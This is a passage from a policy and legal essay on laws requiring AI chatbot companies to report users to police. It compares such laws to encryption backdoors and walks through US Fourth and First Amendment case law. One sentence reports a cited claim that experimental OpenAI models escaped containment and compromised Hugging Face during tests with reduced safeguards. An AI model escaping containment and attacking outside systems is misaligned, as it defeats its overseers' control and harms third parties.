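The company would still have to change the app so that the app could hide a participant. Apple, Google and WhatsApp were among 47 organisations, companies and experts who objected in 2019 that users could then no longer trust the app to tell them who was in a conversation. A corrupt employee or a hacker who took control of this function could also join other people's chats. Apple and WhatsApp have since added checks that help users detect unexpected keys, and the companies would probably have to undermine these checks to add a ghost user.

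Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed another design in 2018. A phone maker would keep a key that could recover the passcode of a phone that police had seized. Companies already protect the equally dangerous keys that authenticate their software updates, so he thought they could protect this one. The seizure requirement would prevent remote mass surveillance. But a company might have to use the unlocking key every day to answer police requests, and each use would give somebody a chance to misuse it.

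The table separates replies that reduce the security risk from those that offer a reason to accept it.

| Reply to the security argument | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| Two agencies each hold part of the key | Reduces the risk, because a thief needs both parts. The parts still come together at each use. |
| The company adds a ghost user | Removes the store of keys, but puts a hidden function in the app. |
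| Police must physically seize the phone | Prevents remote use by the police, but someone must still guard the unlocking key. |
| A judge approves each search | Reduces misuse by the police, but doesn't stop hackers. |
| Police lose cases to encryption | Gives a reason to accept the risk. |
| Police have long been able to tap telephones | Shows that the public has accepted a similar risk before. |

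The British government relies mainly on the last two replies. A spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". This is a good argument that police access can be legitimate. But breaking down a suspect's door doesn't damage his neighbours' locks, whereas an encryption backdoor can weaken other users' security. A phone backup may also contain years of photos, messages and medical records, while a telephone tap revealed only calls.

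A legislature may still decide that catching more criminals is worth making everyone's data somewhat easier to steal. Supporters of a backdoor can honestly defend that choice, but the number of unsolved crimes doesn't show that it would be safe.

### How far the comparison fits AI reporting

Requiring an ordinary chatbot company to report some of its users does not weaken encryption, so Clipper's failure is not an argument against such a law. The encryption dispute, including the *Podchasov* ruling, is relevant only to products such as Meta's private WhatsApp mode.

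A reporting system can also be safer than a wiretap system. An intruder who controls a wiretap system may be able to choose whom to listen to. A reporting system can be one-way, so that the police receive what the company sends but have no way to search its records. A bill should require this design.

**Stored flags** would still create a new target. In the worked example of 1.2 billion users, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.2 million people a week. If the company kept every flag for a year, it would have about 62 million mistaken ones. It may already store the same chats, but the flags would save a thief from having to search them for the compromising ones. The conversations sent to the police would be especially useful to criminals and foreign spies, for the same reason that the court-ordered information copied by Salt Typhoon was useful.

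Woo warns that AI is making such systems harder to protect. In an October speech, *Bill C-22*, he cited OpenAI's disclosure that experimental models had escaped containment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He acknowledged that the tests were run with reduced safeguards.

Legislators can make the problem larger or smaller. *The Bill C-22 Surveillance Map* (Geist, 2026) reports that Canada's senators voted 8 to 5 against limiting the bill's retention duty to metadata that companies already collect. Metadata includes records of where a phone has been, so companies may have to create location histories that don't exist today. A chatbot law could instead require companies to delete dismissed flags within a week and keep only the totals, which would be enough to calculate error rates.

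**Secret changes** to the reporting rules are another danger. Britain concealed its notice to Apple for almost two years, and OpenMedia (2026), a Canadian digital-rights group, objects that C-22 also allows secret ministerial orders and gags. A similar power could force an AI company to apply reporting criteria different from those it publishes. Police need secrecy about individual suspects, but Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer quoted by Martin, argues that an order affecting millions of users doesn't deserve the protection given to a live operation. A bill could therefore invalidate any unpublished change to the reporting criteria.

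### A second country asks for the same channel

Suppose Country A requires AI companies to report users who are planning an attack with a weapon. One company writes instructions for its monitoring model, hires reviewers and builds a secure connection to Country A's police. The reviewers dismiss most of the model's flags and report a few credible threats to the police.

Country B then orders the company to use the same channel to report people who "discredit the armed forces". Russia has punished this since 2022, so such an order is plausible. The company would need to add a paragraph to the monitoring instructions, connect B's police to the channel and hire reviewers who know the language. Police could then come to a woman's home because she wrote "My brother died in a war we should never have started".

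Before A's law, the company could have told B that it had no system for reporting users according to a government's criteria, but now it has one. It can object that A's rule protects lives while B's suppresses criticism, and most people in A would agree. B's officials will reply that each country decides what is a crime. The company can then comply, refuse and risk fines or the arrest of local staff, or leave B, as Signal threatens to do in Canada.

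B could reject compliance limited to its own borders and demand reports about its citizens abroad, including an exile in Country A who uses the chatbot to draft an article about the war. If the order is secret, the exile and A's government might not learn of it.

This argument has limits. China has required AI providers to report users' illegal activity since 2023 and didn't need a democratic country's example to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor their users without a mandate, so B could make its demand today. The provider of an ordinary chatbot can't truthfully answer that it is unable to read the messages, as a company with end-to-end encryption can. A's law therefore gives B less than an encryption backdoor would, mostly a tested reporting system and a precedent to cite.

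Country A can limit even that advantage. Its law could cover only users within its territory and forbid companies from sending conversations to a foreign government except under a treaty that requires judicial review. The US Stored Communications Act already restricts what American providers may disclose to foreign governments, but it is unclear whether the act applies to chatbots. An explicit ban would give the company a legal reason to refuse Country B's demands, although it may not help employees who live in Country B.

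## What US constitutional law allows

An American court would test a reporting mandate mainly against the Fourth and First Amendments to the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. A judge may grant one only if there is good reason to expect evidence in the place they want to search. The First Amendment protects speech and, in many situations, the right not to speak. Users charged because of a report would rely on the Fourth Amendment, while AI companies would rely mostly on the First.

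### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company found bags of white powder in a damaged package and called a federal drug agent, who inspected it without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because the agent learned only what the employees had already discovered. This private-search doctrine clearly covers an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic who reads a threat and decides to send it to the police.

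The doctrine does not cover a company that searches as the government's agent. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules on alcohol and drug tests for railway workers. Some rules required tests after serious accidents, while others only allowed testing. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the rules overrode conflicting union contracts, gave the government a right to the results and made clear that it wanted the testing. The Fourth Amendment can therefore apply even if a bill only says that companies "may" search. The Court still upheld the tests as reasonable, since their purpose was to prevent accidents, not to prosecute workers.

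The organisation that receives reports can also count as the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software found a match for one of the four attachments in an email, and NCMEC opened the email and viewed all four. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that NCMEC was a government body or at least a government agent, and that it had searched further than AOL. Courts would probably treat a private clearing house for chatbot reports the same way if a statute gave it similar powers.

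*United States v. Rosenow* (2022) is the most useful ruling for anyone drafting a mandate. Carsten Rosenow used Yahoo and Facebook messages to arrange the sexual abuse of children in the Philippines. Lexipol's *United States v. Rosenow aka Senta* recounts how a money-transfer company's tip led Yahoo to more than 100 users selling abuse material or live-streaming abuse. Yahoo's investigators then contacted the FBI and Homeland Security themselves.

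The Ninth Circuit held that neither Yahoo nor Facebook had acted for the government. Federal law required them to report abuse material they found but did not require them to look for it. De Mello Barreto quotes the court as saying that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Wrestles with Factors that Make an Electronic Service Provider*, Judge Susan Graber disagreed about one of the companies, concluding after she examined the user agreements that it had become a government agent.

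### How a search duty can spoil the evidence

If Congress ordered chatbot providers to detect violent plans, that legal requirement would very likely make them government agents, and their software would be searching everyone's conversations without a warrant or any suspicion. If a court found the search unconstitutional, it would normally exclude the results from a criminal trial, along with other evidence that the police found only because of them.

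Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has bought a rifle and plans to use it at his old workplace. If the company finds his message through monitoring it chose to do, prosecutors can use both the message and the rifle as evidence. If the law required the monitoring, his lawyer can ask the judge to exclude both. A legal requirement to monitor could therefore make him harder to convict. It might still save his former colleagues, because the police would have gone to his home in either case.

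In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court admitted evidence that police had gathered in reasonable reliance on a statute that a court later struck down. The first defendants under a new mandate might therefore go to prison even if they proved that the search was unconstitutional. Police could not rely on the statute this way after a court had struck it down.

The government could also compare a search duty to the safety tests in *Skinner*. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police, saying it wanted to get the women into treatment. The Supreme Court held that this testing was unconstitutional without the patients' consent because its immediate purpose was to produce evidence for the police. A duty to scan chats and alert the police resembles the Charleston policy, while a duty to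 scan them and direct people to a crisis line, as California's AB 1988 proposed, would be easier to defend as a safety measure.

### Files that only software has seen

Google sometimes reports a picture that no one there has opened, because its hash matches that of a picture an employee classified earlier. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police then need a warrant to open it, even when the company searched voluntarily.

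The Ninth Circuit required a warrant for email attachments that no Google employee had viewed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). The Second Circuit agreed in 2024 and the Fourth Circuit in March 2026. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled the opposite way in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020), and the Eleventh Circuit joined them in July with *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). Wisconsin's highest court also sided with the police in a narrow January ruling about a file on Snapchat, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026).

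The courts that require a warrant compare the file to a sealed envelope. They cite *Walter v. United States* (1980), in which someone received a misdirected package of films and read the explicit descriptions on the boxes. The Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to watch the films because the recipient had seen only the labels. These courts treat a hash match as another label, and they add that an employee who once looked at somebody else's copy did not reduce the suspect's privacy in his own files.

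The Eleventh Circuit answers that software computes a hash from the picture's data, so a match shows that a person at Google has already judged the identical file. It also considers a computer less likely than a person to confuse two pictures. The two courts disagree partly because the Eleventh Circuit had uncontested testimony about the accuracy of hash matching, while the Fourth Circuit complained that it had none.

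The hash described in *Brillhart* changes if anyone alters the file at all. A perceptual hash match shows only that two pictures are very similar, not that they are the same file. Judges may overlook this difference because PhotoDNA, the perceptual hashing program Snapchat used in the Wisconsin case, has a very low error rate.

The rulings that favour the police fit chatbot messages much less well. When a classifier flags "By Friday they will all be very sorry", no employee has judged the same message before. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search requires a human being. A statute can avoid the problem by requiring an employee to read the conversation and send the police only the passages he or she has read. This review would also reduce errors.

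So far the split has helped few defendants. Independent Women's *What Google Finds the Government Sees* (2026), an opinion piece critical of warrantless file viewing, notes that the Second Circuit admitted the evidence because the officer had acted in good faith, and that the Fourth Circuit did not exclude the evidence in its case either. In July, the D.C. Circuit (2026) avoided the dispute by assuming that the police had needed a warrant. It still admitted the files because a magistrate judge had later authorised the government to open them.

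The Supreme Court may resolve the disagreement. The defendant in the Snapchat case asked for review in April, and the Court scheduled his petition for its conference on 28 September, according to the docket in *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

### Privacy in conversations that a company stores

Fourth Amendment claims about chats also depend on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what they typed. For decades, the third-party doctrine suggested they would not. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976), about bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about dialled telephone numbers, that people give up this expectation when they voluntarily hand information to a company.

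The Court had already upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto explains that the Court upheld the law because it covered specific kinds of transaction, served a clear law-enforcement purpose and gave the government no direct access to bank records without legal process. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted to uphold the law, warned that much wider reporting rules would raise serious constitutional questions. A law requiring AI companies to keep every conversation would be hard to defend as similarly specific, because chats can be about anything.

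Courts have since given digital records more protection. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that police need a warrant for emails stored with a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended Fourth Amendment protection to a week of location records held by mobile-phone companies. The Court stressed that such records are extremely revealing and that people can hardly avoid creating them.

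The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union had obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building, which led them to Okello Chatrie. The government argued that it had not needed a warrant, because it had examined only two hours of his movements and he had chosen to turn on Google's Location History.

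Five Supreme Court justices rejected both arguments in an opinion by Elena Kagan, and Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applies however little the police collect, and said that almost everything people do on a phone requires some kind of opt-in. It described Location History as a "personal journal", comparable to emails, documents and photographs that users regard as their own even when Google stores them. A lower court still has to decide whether the warrant was valid.

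Much of this applies even more strongly to chatbots. Someone who discusses a divorce with ChatGPT every evening reveals more than her phone's location records would. In March 2025 de Mello Barreto wrote that the main weakness in the case for protecting chats under *Carpenter* was that users type them consciously, whereas a phone creates location records automatically. *Chatrie* makes that distinction much less important.

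The government would still have reasonable arguments. Best Lawyers cautions that *Chatrie* concerned location, so its reasoning may extend to a chat log but its holding does not. A chatbot company also differs from an email provider because it supplies the thing the user is talking to, rather than carrying messages to somebody else. Prosecutors could cite *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), in which the union leader Jimmy Hoffa confided in a government informant. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a criminal's mistaken trust in the person he confides in.

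*Hoffa* seems a poor fit, because people who confide in a chatbot do not usually imagine they are telling OpenAI's staff. The test in *Chatrie* was whether users had shared their information in the ordinary sense, meaning that they wanted a company to see or use it. But the privacy-law blog TeachPrivacy points out that banks and telephones were also indispensable in the 1970s, when the Court refused to protect their records. A judge who found *Chatrie*'s distinction unconvincing could read the ruling narrowly. Even so, courts now seem more likely than not to protect chats.

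As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided this question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. His ruling did not address searches. Kerr's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025) explains that three of Pennsylvania's seven supreme court justices found no constitutional privacy right in Google search terms. Both decisions came before *Chatrie*.

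Investigators already obtain warrants for some chats. In September 2025, federal agents were looking for a child-exploitation suspect who had told an undercover officer about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the resulting warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the person who had typed that prompt. Stanford CIS argues that the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for both prompts and answers. That requirement would protect users whatever the courts decide about the Fourth Amendment.

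Companies' terms of service could weaken this protection. *Blocker v. United States, Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026) asks the Supreme Court whether accepting terms that let a company review and disclose files also lets the government search them without a warrant. The Fourth Circuit has rejected similar reasoning. According to the Defender Services Office's summary, *Fourth Circuit Holds Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Widening Circuit Split* (2026), knowing that Google might look at their files does not mean that customers expect the government to look.

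*Chatrie* could even threaten a law that only requires reporting. The police conduct a search when they demand private location data from a company, and a statute that makes a company hand over private chats is also a government demand. The government would answer that the police learn nothing beyond what an employee has already read. It could also point to a footnote in which the Supreme Court preserved the exception for emergencies. A duty to report only imminent threats to life would therefore be easier to defend than a duty to report all talk of serious violence.

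### Apple, the FBI and compelled code

AI companies would object that a mandate forces them to speak, or to write software against their will. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the government tried to make it build a tool for the FBI.

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, before police killed them. The FBI had Farook's work iPhone and permission to search it from its owner, the county that had employed him. But it didn't have the passcode, and the phone imposed delays between guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones.

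On 16 February 2016 prosecutors obtained an order from Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. The order required Apple to supply software that would disable the phone's automatic erasing and the delays between passcode guesses, and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Apple could restrict the software to this one phone and keep it on its own premises.

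Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, announced the company's opposition in a public letter, and its lawyers asked Pym to cancel the order. They argued that Congress had never given courts this power, and that other investigators would soon demand the same tool. Erik Neuenschwander, the Apple privacy manager who later defended the decision not to scan iCloud, estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

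Apple also argued that code is speech. Its engineers would have to write a program that removed protections they believed in, and Apple would have to digitally sign it as genuine. The company said this would force it to express a view it rejected. Prosecutors replied that they wanted a working tool and did not care what it expressed.

An earlier ruling gave each side some support. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that decrypted DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. The prosecutors had the stronger argument on this point, since hardly anyone outside Apple would have read the code. But *Corley* concerned a ban on distributing an existing program, which is different from ordering a company to write a new one.

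On 29 February James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused to order Apple to unlock a drug dealer's iPhone. According to the government, Apple had helped with about 70 earlier phones. Orenstein held that the All Writs Act does not give courts a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant. He therefore did not have to decide any First Amendment question.

The day before Pym's hearing in March, the FBI said that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the San Bernardino phone. A week later the FBI had unlocked it, and Pym cancelled the order at the government's request. In April somebody gave investigators the passcode to the Brooklyn phone, and prosecutors dropped that case too. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that an FBI technical unit had begun asking its outside suppliers for help only shortly before prosecutors went to court,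 and that one supplier had nearly finished a solution by then.

No appeals court ruled on Apple's arguments. A new reporting law would remove the best of them, because it would grant the power that Orenstein found Congress had not granted. Courts have not settled whether the government can compel a company to write code.

### Compelled reports and the model's own words

Courts have dealt with other forms of compelled speech for longer. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government can usually make businesses disclose plain facts about their services if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome.

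The Court narrowed that rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. Five justices found the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, partly because abortion is a controversial subject.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies tell the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass, and concluded that the law was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to state opinions on contested political subjects.

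Under the *X Corp.* ruling, a US version of Canada's proposed duty to publish criteria for police referrals might face a stronger speech objection than a duty to forward a death threat, even though publishing criteria is the lighter mandate. The law would be safer if it required companies to disclose facts, such as the number of reports and whether an employee reviewed each one, and avoided definitions of extremism. A reporting duty should likewise require the company to send the user's words but not to certify that the user is dangerous.

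Users have First Amendment rights of their own. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the state can punish someone for a threat only if he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his words as threatening. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary could argue that he never expected another person to read what he wrote. That argument might defeat a criminal charge without making the company's report unlawful, because police can investigate a statement even if the state cannot punish it.

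Requiring changes to the model itself raises the question of whether its output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

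A company could argue that training a model resembles editing a newspaper, because the company chooses which values the model follows and what it refuses to say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether this would hold if an AI chose the posts by itself. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude is good evidence that people at Anthropic make some of these choices deliberately, and a law that required Claude to report its users would override one of them.

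Anthropic sued the federal government in 2026 after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dispute reportedly began partly because the company wanted to stop officials from using its products for mass domestic surveillance. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked measures against Anthropic, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge.

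Lin's ruling helps an AI company that suffers retaliation for objecting to a mandate. It offers much less guidance on whether Congress could impose one, since a law that applied to every provider would not single out a critic.

### Three statutes before a court

Suppose Congress is choosing between three laws. The first requires a provider to report a threat to kill once an employee has read it. The second requires the provider to search every conversation for such threats. The third requires it to train its model to alert the police directly.

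| Statute | Strongest challenge | Government's best answer | How settled is the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what you find | After *Chatrie*, taking private chats from a company by law may be a search that needs a warrant | An employee has already read the threat, and police may act without a warrant in an emergency | Fairly settled for abuse images; untested for chats |
| Search everything | The provider becomes a government agent and searches people without suspicion | The purpose is safety, as in *Skinner*, and police may rely on a statute until a court strikes it down | No direct ruling, but *Rosenow* and *Ferguson* favour the challengers |
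| Train the model to report | The law compels both a search of every conversation and speech by the company | The law regulates what a product does, and a confidant may inform the police, as in *Hoffa* | Hardly settled at all |

The reporting law is the safest, provided it leaves companies free in practice not to search. If regulators fined every provider that found nothing, a defendant could cite *Skinner* to argue that the company had no real choice. The statute should state expressly that it creates no duty to monitor and that regulators may not penalise a company for declining to monitor.

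A law that requires searching faces a constitutional objection even if every report is accurate, because the software examines everyone before there is any reason for suspicion. The emergency exception does little to answer this objection, since the government needs signs of an emergency before it searches. If Congress wants to require both reporting and searching, it should put the two duties in separate sections and state that either can remain in force without the other. Otherwise, a court that strikes down the search duty might also strike down the reporting duty.

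The company could also challenge the training law on speech grounds, and the user could still challenge it as a search. The government could compare the model to Hoffa's confidant, but that man informed on a particular target, whereas a compelled model would monitor every user. If a company reviewer checked the model's alert first, the police would receive something a person had already read, but the monitoring would still not be voluntary.

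The laws would also differ in how soon users could challenge them. A company could challenge any of these laws before it took effect, but users would find that harder. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that people who feared secret surveillance could not sue because they could not show that it would reach them. If a law required everyone to be searched, users could show this more easily. Under the reporting law, courts might not rule on users' rights until a criminal defendant whose messages had alarmed a reviewer raised the issue.
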